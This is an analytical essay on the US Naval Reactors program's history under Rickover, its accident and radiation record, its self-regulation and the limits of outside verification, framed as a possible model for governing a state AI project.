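# Admiral Rickover's Naval Reactors Program: Its Safety Record, Its Methods and Whether They Could Govern a State AI Project

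## What is Naval Reactors and how did it begin?

Naval Reactors is the United States government office in charge of the nuclear plants that power the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. It is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and a single admiral directs it. Its staff set the designs, buy the equipment, oversee the shipyards, train the crews and regulate the plants' safety, and they remain responsible for the reactors after the ships retire. Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineering officer, led the program from its start in 1948 until 1982. The program is relevant to whether a government could safely run a frontier AI project (one that builds the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day) because few state programs have handled a dangerous technology for so long.

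### How a reactor drives a ship

A nuclear ship is a steamship with a reactor in place of the boiler fire. In the reactor's core, neutrons split uranium atoms, a process called fission. Each split releases heat and more neutrons, which split more atoms. Operators regulate this chain reaction with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Pulling the rods out lets the reaction grow until it just sustains itself, when the reactor is called "critical". Driving the rods in all at once shuts the reactor down rapidly, which is called a scram.

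All American nuclear warships now use pressurized-water reactors. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), an overview that the program publishes about itself, pumps circulate water, called the primary coolant, around a welded, closed loop that runs through the reactor and the steam generators. The water carries heat away from the reactor core, and high pressure keeps it from boiling. In the steam generators, the heat passes through a watertight boundary to a second loop of water, which is at lower pressure and boils. The steam spins the turbines that turn the propellers and make the ship's electricity, then condenses and returns to the steam generators. Because the two loops never mix, radioactive particles in the primary coolant stay out of the turbines.

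Fission also gives off radiation, so builders surround the reactor with shielding. The shielding is the heaviest part of the plant (U.S. Naval Institute, 1970), and its weight shaped much of the first design. A smaller reactor needs less shielding but requires highly enriched uranium, which has a much larger share of the kind that splits easily. In the late 1940s, the weapons programs had priority for nearly all of this uranium.

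This process burns nothing, so it needs no air. Nuclear power lets an aircraft carrier make long voyages at high speed without fuel tankers, but it matters far more for a submarine. American submarines in 1947 could make about 10 knots deep under water for about an hour before their batteries ran down. The crew then had to surface or raise a snorkel (a breathing tube for the diesel engines), and either could reveal them to an enemy. The Navy's most promising alternative was a German engine that drew its oxygen from hydrogen peroxide, but it offered only six hours at 25 knots. The main limit on a nuclear submarine's submerged patrol is how much food it can carry for the crew.

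### From Oak Ridge to the *Nautilus*

In the spring of 1946 the Manhattan Project, the wartime organization that had built the atomic bomb, invited companies and government agencies to send engineers to its laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to help design an experimental power reactor. The Navy sent five officers and three civilians. Nobody ever built that reactor, but the Navy's people learned about reactor design.

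Rickover, then a 46-year-old captain, was the senior officer in the Navy's group at Oak Ridge. He had spent the war running the electrical section of the Bureau of Ships, the Navy's ship-design office, where he kept control of engineering decisions while other sections passed theirs to the field. *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), the official history of the program's early years, describes his selection as contested. Rear Admiral Earle Mills, soon to be the bureau's chief, picked him over the captain proposed by the bureau's machinery designers. As a concession to the objectors, Mills gave him no formal authority over the group. Rickover gained it by persuading his Army superiors at Oak Ridge to let him write the other officers' fitness reports, on which their promotions depended. He then had the group cover every course and lecture at the laboratory and write up what they learned.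 In November 1946 he estimated that a shipboard plant would take five to eight years with the resources then available.

The larger obstacle was the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, exclusive authority over nuclear development. When the Commission took over in January 1947, its most pressing job was making plutonium for weapons, and its staff treated reactors largely as a research subject. In July 1948 the Commission's general manager told General Electric to shift as much effort as it could from the Navy's reactor to a "breeder", a design meant to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumed.

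Mills had put Rickover in charge of dealing with the Commission a week earlier. Rickover drafted a protest for Mills to sign and a cover letter for the Secretary of the Navy to forward it to the Secretary of Defense. He had the signatures within 48 hours. On August 4, 1948, Mills set up a Nuclear Power Branch in the Bureau of Ships, known as Code 390, with Rickover at its head.

Westinghouse signed a preliminary agreement in December 1948 and a full contract in July 1949, and opened the Bettis laboratory on a former airport outside Pittsburgh. General Electric kept working on its breeder reactor until it became clear that the reactor would not produce more fuel than it consumed. In April 1950 the company assigned about half the technical staff of its Knolls laboratory in Schenectady, New York, to a submarine power plant cooled by liquid sodium, a design the Navy later gave up.

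Westinghouse's first plant was a full-scale prototype on land, built inside a section of submarine hull in the Idaho desert. The reactor scrammed repeatedly, mostly because of over-sensitive instruments, before it went critical on March 30, 1953. Over the next two months, the engineers cut the number of circuits that could trigger a scram by three quarters. The plant produced its first useful power on May 31.

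In late June the staff planned a 24-hour test at full power, but Rickover ordered 100 hours. At about the sixtieth hour the generators began to malfunction, the nuclear instruments became erratic and a large coolant pump started making strange noises. Rickover, who was in Washington, refused every request to shut down. The crew plotted a simulated voyage on a chart of the North Atlantic and stopped the test when the ship would have reached Ireland. Hewlett and Duncan defend the decision on the ground that only the machinery was at risk, never the reactor. That may be right, though problems with a coolant pump and nuclear instruments come close to being risks to the reactor. Rickover later had a reputation for caution, but he would push equipment very hard once he was satisfied that the core was safe.

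Rickover nearly lost the job the same year. Navy boards had twice passed him over for rear admiral, and the rules required him to retire on June 30, 1953. His staff took the case to Congress and the press. The Senate Armed Services Committee then held up 39 other officers' promotions while it looked into the selection system, and the Navy found a way to keep and promote him. Hewlett and Duncan count hostility and isolation within the Navy among the consequences.

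USS *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered ship, left its dock at Groton, Connecticut, on January 17, 1955. A loud noise in one of the reduction gears almost ended the trial within minutes, but the engineers traced it to a loose locking pin, which they replaced. As the submarine passed into Long Island Sound, a signalman flashed "Underway on nuclear power" to the escorting tug. On a cruise to Puerto Rico that spring, *Nautilus* covered 1,300 miles underwater in 84 hours, about ten times as far as any submarine had gone without surfacing.

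### One officer in two agencies

By law the Commission controlled the nuclear part of the plant: the core, its pressure vessel, the controls, and the primary coolant up to the point where it transferred its heat. The Navy controlled the turbines and the hull. Neither agency could build the ship alone, so the same people worked for both, an arrangement that the U.S. Naval Institute account calls the "double hat". From early 1949 Rickover ran Code 390 in the Bureau of Ships and the Naval Reactors Branch in the Commission's division of reactor development, and his Washington officers staffed both.

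According to Hewlett and Duncan, Rickover's posts in both the Navy and the Commission meant that neither agency could easily keep information from him or act without his knowledge. When one was slow, he could act as an official of the other, and he could combine staff and money that neither would have supplied by itself. When both were stuck, he would write a letter for Lawrence Hafstad, the Commission's director of reactor development, asking the Navy to do something, and then write the Navy's approval for Mills.

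In practice, Rickover often came close to approving his own requests, but his superiors had to sign them. Hewlett and Duncan say these approvals were "never automatic" and often took weeks of persuasion. Hafstad was a nuclear physicist and Mills knew more about the technology than any other senior officer in the Navy, so neither was easy to fool in those first years. It is harder to say how much of a check this remained after Mills left (his successor had taken over by April 1950).

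Rickover used his double position in a dispute over the Idaho prototype. The manager of the Commission's test station wanted to control construction on his site. Rickover wanted Westinghouse to answer for all of it, because he thought he could not hold the company responsible for work that someone else supervised. After two months of deadlock, he spoke as a naval officer rather than as Hafstad's subordinate and threatened to build the plant somewhere else. The schedule made this impractical, but the threat worked, and Rickover's people kept control of construction under the station manager's nominal authority.

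This structure was the unplanned result of the statute and two years of bargaining. Hewlett and Duncan doubt that any of the leaders involved would have chosen one so complicated. It would be hard to copy, because although a new program could easily reproduce the two titles, Rickover's freedom of action came from how he used them.

### The program today

The two-agency arrangement has survived several reorganizations. The Commission's role passed in the 1970s to what became the Department of Energy. Since 2000 the program has also been part of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the semi-autonomous agency in that department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The current director, Admiral William Houston, is also one of that agency's deputy administrators. A 1982 executive order, since written into law, sets out the director's responsibilities.

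The U.S. Department of Energy describes the Naval Reactors headquarters in Washington as small. Engineers there make all the major technical decisions, including those about design, purchasing, maintenance and training. Headquarters representatives work at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors to watch how others carry out those decisions.

Most of the program's staff work elsewhere. Bettis and Knolls, which the government owns and a contractor runs, have nearly 8,000 staff between them. The same contractor operates a prototype in New York State and a facility in Idaho that examines used fuel. Another company, Bechtel Plant Machinery, buys the major components, the heaviest of which take suppliers four to eight years to make. Two private shipyards, Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News in Virginia, build the ships. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy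 Next-Generation Attack Submarine (SSN[X]) Program*, no other yard in the country can build a nuclear-powered vessel. Four public yards (Norfolk, Portsmouth, Puget Sound and Pearl Harbor) share the work of overhauling, refueling and retiring the ships. The six yards together employ about 70,000 people.

In December 2024 the program had 97 reactors in operation, most of them in its 11 aircraft carriers and 66 submarines. The department's overview gives slightly different submarine totals on different pages. Since the 1950s the program has accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

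Naval Reactors also remains responsible for its plants long after they shut down. Houston (2026), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, told a Senate subcommittee that the Department of Energy had finished clearing the site of the *Nautilus* prototype in Idaho and had returned the land to the program, 73 years after the reactor there first went critical.

### Why people study it as a safety culture

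A safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that decide how an organization treats hazards when no rule or inspector compels it. Examples include an operator reporting his own mistake when nobody saw it, or a manager stopping a job over a reading that probably comes from a faulty gauge. These habits are hard to observe from outside, so writers on the subject look for organizations with a severe hazard, a long record and a detailed account of their working methods.

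Naval Reactors crews live close to their reactors for months at a time, and the Navy has replaced those crews many times over. According to Williams (2026), in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, the program's ships have traveled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power without a reactor accident. The program defines an accident as damage to the core that releases fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, and calls lesser leaks and errors incidents. Williams credits the record to Rickover's perfectionism and says the personal accountability he demanded is still fundamental to the organization. In *Naval Reactors (NR)*, Krahn recommended the program's ways of choosing and training people to the rest of the Department of Energy, disputing what he called a pervasive view that the program was too different for anyone to learn from.

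These sources are sympathetic to the program. Williams is a former submarine officer who now heads the agency the program belongs to, and Krahn used to be one of the program's engineers. The official history was also Rickover's idea. Hewlett and Duncan took it on after insisting on open files and on a review limited to secrets and factual errors. They said they were drawn to the project because, if Rickover had a "magic formula" for developing reactors, other people ought to be able to use it. The first problem they foresaw was that neither Rickover nor his staff could say what the formula was.

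## What is the safety record, and how much does it prove?

Anyone looking for Rickover's formula assumes that his program's results were unusually good. The main evidence is that the program has never had a reactor accident. That claim is narrower than it may seem, and on its own it cannot show that naval reactors are safer than civil ones. Comparison with the Soviet navy's experience gives stronger evidence that the program did unusually well.

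### What the program claims

According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the program has never had a reactor accident, and none of the radioactivity it released has harmed people's health or the environment. The newest totals come from the program's own staff. Jones (2025), in *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*, gave totals of 273 reactors and more than 7,700 reactor-years. Reactor-years are a more useful measure than the 179 million miles that Houston (2026) cited in *Access anywhere, anytime*, because a reactor can overheat while the ship is tied to a pier.

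Only core damage that releases fission products counts as an accident. A leak of primary coolant is an incident, and so is an operator's error that did not harm the fuel. The sinkings of the submarines *Thresher* (1963) and *Scorpion* (1968) do not count as accidents either, because surveys of both wrecks found no sign of radioactivity from the fuel, according to *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026).

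This definition is reasonable because most of a reactor's dangerous radioactivity is inside the fuel. The coolant mainly carries cobalt-60, which forms when neutrons strike traces of metal worn or corroded from the plant. But an organization could have frequent near misses and still keep a perfect record under this definition.

The second part of the claim depends on what counts as an adverse effect, because the ships do release some radioactivity. Mueller and colleagues put the yearly total within 12 miles of shore at less than 0.002 curie (a unit of radioactivity) for the whole fleet and its bases, which is less than the natural radioactivity in the seawater that one submarine displaces. Farther out, the ships release up to 0.4 curie a year. Both figures exclude tritium, a weakly radioactive form of hydrogen. The fleet releases less than 200 curies of tritium a year, nearly all in the open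 ocean, where the natural amount is vastly larger. The near-shore figure applies only from 1971, 16 years after *Nautilus* first went to sea.

Workers' total radiation exposure in the program in 2025 was about 2% of its 1966 peak (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026, *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities*). No worker has received more than 2 rem (a unit of radiation dose) in a year since 1979, and the federal limit is 5. The average career total is below 1 rem. By the standard estimate, if 10,000 workers each received 1 rem, about four would die of cancer in addition to the 2,000 who would die of it anyway. No study could reliably detect so small an increase, so "no adverse effect" means no measurable effect.

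The injury claims are harder to interpret. Mueller and colleagues count 1,902 claims for radiation injury and 73 awards up to 2025, and the Navy considers every award unjustified. Since 2023, the program has excluded new claims filed with the Department of Veterans Affairs from this count, and the department granted 128 of those in 2025 alone. The Navy has a serious argument here, since 89% of the lifetime doses in the 2025 claims were under 1 rem and the department also weighs factors other than dose. Still, the published total now omits most of the awards.

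### The known incidents

The best-documented leak at sea happened aboard the submarine USS *Guardfish* on April 21, 1973. It was submerged 370 miles southwest of Puget Sound when primary coolant began to leak, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). The crew surfaced, ventilated and decontaminated the ship, and repaired the plant without help.

The public learned of this 16 years later from William Arkin of the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, and Joshua Handler of Greenpeace. The Deseret News reported that the ship's deck log for that day had no mention of a leak and that Navy spokesmen could not explain why. Arkin called it "a major nuclear accident", but the Navy called it a minor mishap with no damage to the reactor, so it was not an accident by the program's definition. Willis Rich, who had commanded the ship, also thought it was minor but added that "you can't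 take that lightly". Arkin said that five crewmen went to a hospital for radiation monitoring, while the Los Angeles Times reported four. Neither newspaper reported how much coolant leaked.

Evidence for other leaks in that decade is weaker. *Accidents involving nuclear submarines*, a list in the Australian activist newspaper *Green Left*, includes 500 gallons of cooling water lost from USS *Dace* in Connecticut's Thames River in 1971 and a primary coolant leak from USS *Hawkbill* near Hawaii in 1979.

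Much better figures are available for the leak from USS *Houston*. On July 17, 2008, while the submarine was in dry dock at Pearl Harbor, about a gallon of water spilled from a valve onto a sailor's leg. The water had been in contact with the reactor, though the Navy detected no radioactivity on the sailor, according to the Honolulu Advertiser. Investigators found that the submarine had been leaking since June 2006. The Navy first told Japan about three port calls during that period. A week later, Japan released an American report that added nine earlier ones and gave a larger figure for the radioactivity leaked, according to CBS News' *U.S. Nuke Sub Leaked Radiation, Japan Says*.

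The total was still tiny. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the Navy put it at less than 9.3 microcuries (millionths of a curie) over two years, 8 of them in Guam. This is about half of one percent of the 0.002 curie that the program gives as its yearly ceiling near shore. The length of the leak is more worrying than its size. Reactor operators on the *Houston* took two years to detect it, although when it began in 2006 Japan had the U.S. Government's written assurance, in the *Fact Sheet on U.S. Nuclear Powered Warship (NPW) Safety*, that operators could quickly detect even a very small leak of primary coolant.

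As far as anyone outside the Navy knows, none of these events came close to damaging a core. But they suggest that the program has been less good at detecting and reporting small problems than at avoiding accidents. Hruby (2024), in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program 75th Anniversary*, called the safety record "near flawless", which seems about right.

### What zero accidents can show

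An organization can have a real risk of accidents and be lucky. To see how much risk is compatible with a clean record, suppose that every reactor has the same small chance *r* of an accident in each year, and that accidents are independent of one another. The chance of having none in *T* reactor-years is then

*e*^(−*rT*)

where *e* is about 2.718. This chance falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. With *T* at 7,700, *r* is 3/7,700, or one accident in about 2,600 reactor-years. If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. For a fleet of 97 reactors, it would mean one accident about every 26 years.

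The true rate could be far below the upper bound, which is not a best guess. The table gives the chance of a clean record for several possible rates.

| Accident rate per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 7,700 reactor-years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.7 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 2,600 | 3.0 | 5% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 1 in 11,000 | 0.7 | 50% |

The bound depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate. That assumption pools the first plants of the 1950s with modern ones, although the designs, crews and shipyards have all changed. If the early plants were riskier, today's rate is probably well below the bound, but if standards have slipped or ships have aged badly, the good years before could hide a higher current rate.

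Using only recent experience relaxes the assumption. The program had about 5,700 reactor-years in 2006 and has added roughly 2,000 since. Those 2,000 alone give an upper bound of one accident in about 670 reactor-years, or one every seven years for the present fleet. Almost nobody would believe a rate that high, but two decades without an accident are too few to rule it out. The reasons for doubting it come from the engineering and the earlier record.

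### Why the civil comparison is weak

A natural comparison is with civil nuclear power, whose best-known American core-damage accident happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. Suppose, for illustration, that civil reactors suffer core damage once in 5,000 reactor-years. A naval program with the same rate would still have had a 21% chance of reaching 7,700 reactor-years without an accident. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 accident-free reactor-years. With 97 reactors, the Navy would need another 75 years to reach that total.

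Naval reactor-years are also quite different from civil ones. The largest naval reactors have less than a fifth of the power of a large American civil plant, according to the U.S. Government. Reactors on aircraft carriers average less than 15% of full power over the life of the ship, whereas civil plants normally run near their maximum. Ships also usually shut their reactors down soon after mooring. If submarines averaged about the same as carriers, 7,700 reactor-years would equal fewer than 1,200 years at full power.

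This matters because much of the danger comes from heat that continues after shutdown. Fission products in the fuel keep decaying, and at first they give off 6–7% of the power the reactor was producing before. A small reactor that has been running at low power has much less of this heat to remove. The Navy's plants can remove it without pumps by natural circulation, in which warm water rises and cool water sinks, and the sea is a last source of cooling water. Some of the program's good record is therefore due to the physics of small reactors, and a civil operator could not get the same benefit by copying the Navy's habits.

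Other differences make the naval job harder. Warship reactors have to change power rapidly, and their designers must allow for battle damage. The fuel is solid metal that can withstand shocks of more than 50 times the force of gravity, over ten times the earthquake loads that designers assume for American civil plants. A reactor can also be dangerous when it is shut down, as the Soviet navy found several times.

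### The Soviet submarine fleet

*Accidents in Nuclear Ships* (Ølgaard, 1996), a survey from Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, lists 61 reported events and judges 41 of them credible. Of those 41, 35 were Soviet or Russian, five American and one French. The list includes fires, flooding and sinkings, so most entries are not reactor accidents as the American program uses the term.

Eight of the Soviet submarine events were probably reactor accidents. In three of them, on K-19 (July 1961), K-27 (May 1968) and K-116 (July 1979), the reactor lost its cooling and fuel melted. The other five, on K-11 (1965), K-140 (1968), K-320 (1970), K-222 (1980) and K-431 (1985), were criticality accidents, in which the chain reaction runs out of control within thousandths of a second and usually destroys the fuel. Ølgaard notes that criticality accidents have always happened in reactors that were shut down,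 for example during refueling or work on the control system. The accidents on K-19, K-27 and K-431 are the best known of the eight, and all three killed people.

Ølgaard knew of no accident of either kind on a Western naval vessel, but the US Army's SL-1 reactor had a criticality accident.

The Soviet navy's accident rate was almost certainly higher than even the American upper bound of one accident in 2,600 reactor-years. For eight accidents to match that bound, the Soviet navy would have needed more than 20,000 reactor-years, or an average of nearly 700 reactors in operation over three decades. The whole world had only about 400 nuclear submarines in service or under construction in 1989, and many of those had a single reactor.

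Soviet submarines accumulated roughly 8,000 reactor-years, assuming an average of about 130 submarines with two reactors each over 30 years. That gives one accident per 1,000 reactor-years. Ølgaard found a rate of the same order of magnitude for nuclear ships generally, though using a broader definition of an accident.

On this estimate the two navies have had similar exposure. If they had also been equally safe, each accident would have been equally likely to happen in either navy, and the chance of all eight being Soviet would have been about 0.4%. If Soviet exposure was twice the American, the chance rises to about 4%. The 4% figure may be fairer, because nearly half of the American reactor-years date from after 1990, when the technology was more mature. Luck is a poor explanation for the difference in either case.

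The comparison with civil reactors leaves open whether small size and low average power explain the American record. They cannot be enough, because the Soviet navy also sent small reactors to sea in submarines under military pressure, and some of its cores melted. Something about how the Americans designed, built or ran their plants made a large difference.

It is much harder to say which of these mattered most. Soviet plants differed in engineering as well as management, and K-27 used a lead-bismuth coolant where nearly all other naval reactors use pressurized water. The clean records of Britain and France are some evidence that a careful navy can avoid melting a core without Rickover. Britain began with American technology, but France developed its reactors separately. Each had fewer than 20 nuclear submarines at the end of the Cold War, so their experience is limited, and a moderate accident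 rate could easily have produced no accidents.

All of this assumes that the lists of accidents are roughly complete. Ølgaard warned that officials may play accidents down and that antinuclear groups may exaggerate them. As a check, he compared the reported Soviet accidents with what was known about damaged and dumped reactors, and found a good match. The American *Guardfish* leak was not public for 16 years. A melted core would be far harder to hide, since the Navy would have to account for a ship out of service and dispose of a wrecked reactor.

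## Who checks the program, and can outsiders verify its record?

Almost every published figure on the program's safety comes from the program itself. Outsiders have good reason to believe that it has never melted a core or badly polluted a harbor. But they mostly have to trust the Navy about small leaks, operators' mistakes and the safety margins in the designs.

### One office in several roles

Naval Reactors approves its own designs, writes the safety rules, oversees how the Navy operates the plants and judges the results. The U.S. Department of Energy calls this "total responsibility", which includes environmental safety and health. For a civil reactor, a manufacturer designs the plant, a power company runs it and a separate government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses and inspects it. The NRC can refuse a license or order a shutdown, but naval reactors don't need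 an NRC license.

The program is also exempt from review by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body that oversees the Energy Department's weapons sites, according to Congress's audit office (GAO, 1991). The 1982 executive order that defines the director's job lets the program set and enforce its own standards.

The program inspects itself intensively. From 1988 to 1990, its field offices carried out 919 formal audits of safety, health and environmental work at the two laboratories and their prototypes, and teams of senior headquarters staff carried out 28 more. In one month of 1989, inspections at the Idaho site found 199 radiological deficiencies, nearly all minor. But the inspectors worked for the program or its contractors.

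In a 1986 accident, sailors removing asbestos at the Kesselring prototype site in New York worked for three months in air that exceeded the federal exposure limit. Five Naval Reactors officials investigated and blamed fundamental weaknesses in how the Knolls laboratory planned and controlled the work. Knolls then rebuilt its asbestos rules, modeling them on its radiation rules. The program investigated its own failure frankly, but it had not taken the same care with an ordinary industrial hazard as it did with radiation.

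### Reviews by outsiders

Outside experts have examined the program's reactor designs at its invitation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel that advises the government on civil reactors, reviewed some of the early prototypes, and the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff reviewed others. The NRC later reviewed major modifications.

These reviews had some effect. When the NRC objected that one prototype could release too much radiation in an accident, the program modified the plant. In another case, the NRC calculated that a severe accident at an Idaho prototype would expose people at the site boundary to more radiation than the civil rules allow, but accepted the plant because almost nobody lived nearby and the emergency plans were good. GAO wrote that the program had acted on "certain comments" from the NRC. Unlike a civil operator, the program was free to ignore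 the rest.

Congress has more power, since it controls the program's budget and can order investigations. It has also protected the program, as when senators helped save Rickover's career in 1953. Its committees have few reactor engineers, so they rely on the director's testimony or on GAO. GAO (1980) examined 17 allegations by two former instructors at the Windsor prototype in Connecticut, who complained of leaking valves, asbestos dust and frequent unplanned shutdowns.

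The most thorough outside review on public record began after further allegations, this time about Knolls. In August 1989 Representative Mike Synar, who chaired a House subcommittee on the environment and energy, asked GAO to examine the laboratories and prototypes. Over 14 months, the auditors wrote to more than 4,000 Knolls workers, inviting them to make contact outside working hours, and followed up the complaints they received. They also took their own air samples and radiation readings, and a nuclear engineer on GAO's staff studied the reactor designs.

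The auditors also read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 incident reports from the nine prototypes since they began operating, including every report since 1983 that the program had ranked as more significant than usual. None of the reports they read described damage to fuel. In a typical case, a trainee removed the wrong fuses and the reactor scrammed.

GAO gave Congress its main findings in April 1991, in testimony published as *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991), and issued the full report in August. GAO found no basis for the allegations of unsafe conditions and made no recommendations, but it did find some imperfect records. It reviewed 16 incidents at Bettis in which workers might have taken radioactive material into their bodies. None had led to an internal dose, but in five the program had later raised its estimate of the workers' external dose.

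This is strong evidence, because the auditors had full access and were looking for problems. However, they reviewed only laboratories and training reactors on land, not ships or shipyards. Their work is also 35 years old, and the program still relies on it. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) cites it as its example of a review by another agency, and also to support Congress's decision in 2000 to leave the program's workers out of a compensation scheme for people who had worked on nuclear weapons. GAO still audits the program, though not always for safety. For example, *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (ExchangeMonitor, 2026) describes a GAO review of the cost of cleaning up retired facilities.

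State and federal environmental agencies have legal authority over the laboratories, but no outside agency regulates the safety of the program's reactors. New York's inspectors, who sometimes arrived unannounced, visited Knolls and Kesselring 24 times between January 1988 and June 1990 and found nothing reportable. Pennsylvania cited Bettis in July 1990 because waste from past decades had polluted the groundwater. The permits listed in the Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Environmental Reports and Permits* require Knolls to make its water-discharge results public, and they also cover its heating boilers.

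### What the annual reports measure

The program publishes several reports on itself each year. In 2026, three of them covered radioactivity in harbors, radiation doses in the fleet and shipyards, and doses at the laboratories. A fourth, *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026), covered general workplace safety. Program employees wrote all four, and the director, Admiral Houston, approved them. T. J. Mueller was the lead author of each and has led the harbor report since 2002.

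In the civil nuclear industry, the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), publishes workers' radiation doses. *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024* (Brock, Hagemeyer and Holcomb, 2026) compiles the latest figures from an NRC database. Brock works for the NRC, and Hagemeyer and Holcomb work for an outside contractor.

The dose figures come from dosimeters, which workers wear to record the radiation they receive. The table gives the program's results for 2025.

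| Group | Total dose (rem) | Average per person (rem) |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 104 | 0.006 |
| Shipyards | 236 | 0.009 |
| Laboratories and prototypes | 25.4 | 0.005 |

The average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources, and even the shipyard average is about 3% of that. Mueller and colleagues report that 65,180 workers at civil reactors have received more than 2 rem in a year since 1980, while nobody in the naval program has. GAO checked the dose records of 153 workers at the laboratories and judged the program's measurements accurate.

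The harbor report relies mainly on sediment samples. The Navy collects about the top inch of sediment around the piers and farther away, and tests it for cobalt-60 from the coolant. In 2025 it took 1,306 samples at 11 locations and detected no cobalt-60. Mueller and colleagues add that at least nine samples from each harbor go to a Department of Energy laboratory as a check. That laboratory is outside the Navy, but Naval Reactors is also part of the Department of Energy.

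Checks by agencies outside the program have become rarer. The Environmental Protection Agency used to survey the harbors and agreed with the Navy's results, but it issued its last two reports in 2005. Some states still take part in the monitoring. Washington's health department, for example, produced a joint sampling report with the Puget Sound shipyard for the year to July 2025.

Suppose that 0.002 curie of cobalt-60, the program's yearly ceiling near shore, settled evenly in the top inch of mud over one square kilometer. At 1.5 tonnes per cubic meter, that mud would weigh about 38,000 tonnes, so each gram would contain roughly 0.05 picocurie (a picocurie is a trillionth of a curie). The Navy's detection limits in 2025 ranged from about 0.01 to 0.09 picocurie per gram. Harbor sampling can therefore barely test the published figure, but it would easily reveal a release a hundred times larger.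 Evidence of such a release would last for years, since cobalt-60 takes 5.3 years to lose half its radioactivity.

The U.S. Department of Energy describes the environmental reports as "proving" that the program has done no harm, which is too strong a word for reports that the program writes about itself. Still, a large false claim about a harbor would be risky, because a state laboratory could test the mud itself and show that the claim was false.

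### Studies of shipyard workers

Health studies provide a separate test, since a serious failure to control or record radiation might show up as extra deaths. In the late 1970s, the Boston Globe described a study of workers at the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard by Dr. T. Najarian and Dr. T. Colton, assisted by the newspaper's staff. The study suggested that workers exposed to radiation had died of cancer at twice the expected rate and of leukemia at five times the expected rate.

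In 1978 Congress ordered the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, to investigate, and appointed nine outside experts to oversee the work. NIOSH studied everyone who had worked at the yard since 1952. In December 1980 it reported no excess of cancer deaths. It later traced the difference between its findings and those of the original research to shortcomings in the original research.

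Later studies looked for smaller effects. In 2005 NIOSH found that the risk of dying from leukemia rose slightly with dose. For a worker with the average career dose of 1 rem, it estimated that the lifetime risk rose from 0.33% to 0.36%. That estimate was based on only 34 cases among 11,791 radiation workers. A larger study in 2007, which added workers from four Department of Energy sites, estimated about a fifth of that extra risk, and its margin of error included zero. In 2015 NIOSH combined data from the same kinds of sites and found a small but statistically significant increase in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, again based on few cases.

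The largest studies come from Johns Hopkins University, which first reported on nuclear shipyard workers in 1991. Its 2022 update covered 372,047 workers at six naval and two private shipyards from 1957 to 2011. Radiation workers had slightly lower death rates from cancer and leukemia than their coworkers or the general population. Two papers in 2024 expanded the group to 437,937 workers and again found lower cancer mortality among radiation workers overall. Cancers of the lung and airways were an exception, though the researchers thought smoking and asbestos might explain this.

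Comparing radiation workers with the general population provides weak evidence, because people with jobs tend to be healthier than people without them. Comparing them with their coworkers is better, although the people chosen for radiation work may have been healthier to begin with. The researchers also had to rely on employers' records for the doses.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that all but one of the shipyard studies found no discernible link between radiation and cancer deaths. That conclusion is a little generous, given the myeloma and airway results in their own summary. They also calculate that detecting the expected increase in lung cancer would take more than 500,000 people exposed to 1 rem each. Even the Johns Hopkins group is smaller than that, and many of its members had no radiation exposure. Still, the studies make the large effects Najarian reported very unlikely. The clearest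 harm they found was from asbestos, which had raised death rates from related diseases among both radiation workers and their coworkers.

### What an outsider can verify

Outsiders can test some of the program's claims much more easily than others. They can most easily check whether there has been a large release of radioactivity near a port, because it would show up in mud, shellfish and shoreline radiation levels, which they can measure themselves.

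A small leak is much harder to detect. If the 8 microcuries that USS *Houston* leaked in Guam had all been cobalt-60, and had settled evenly over an area larger than about one soccer field, today's sampling there would have missed it. In the open ocean there is nothing useful to sample, so the program's figure of at most 0.4 curie a year released far from shore depends entirely on the Navy's accounts. The *Guardfish* leak was in the open ocean too, and no sampling revealed it.

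Near misses leave no trace outside the ship, so the only evidence of them is what the crew writes down. The prototypes produced an impressive 12,000 reports in 247 reactor-years, or about one a week from each reactor. But the public cannot read them, and Navy crews have sometimes falsified logs. Even a published count would be hard to interpret, because the program has repeatedly widened its definition of a radiological incident to include smaller errors. The count could therefore rise while safety improved.

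Design margins, the gaps between what a plant can survive and what it is likely to face, are secret too. Here, though, an outsider with a security clearance can check them well, because the drawings and calculations stay in the files and the reviewer does not depend on sailors to report mistakes. GAO's engineer and the NRC's staff both checked the prototypes' margins this way.

### Secrecy and self-regulation

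The case for secrecy is serious. Nuclear ships made up about 40% of the Navy's major vessels in 1991 and carried all of its long-range nuclear missiles. The program's deputy director told GAO that details of the ships' plants could reveal their capabilities to an enemy or help another country build its own.

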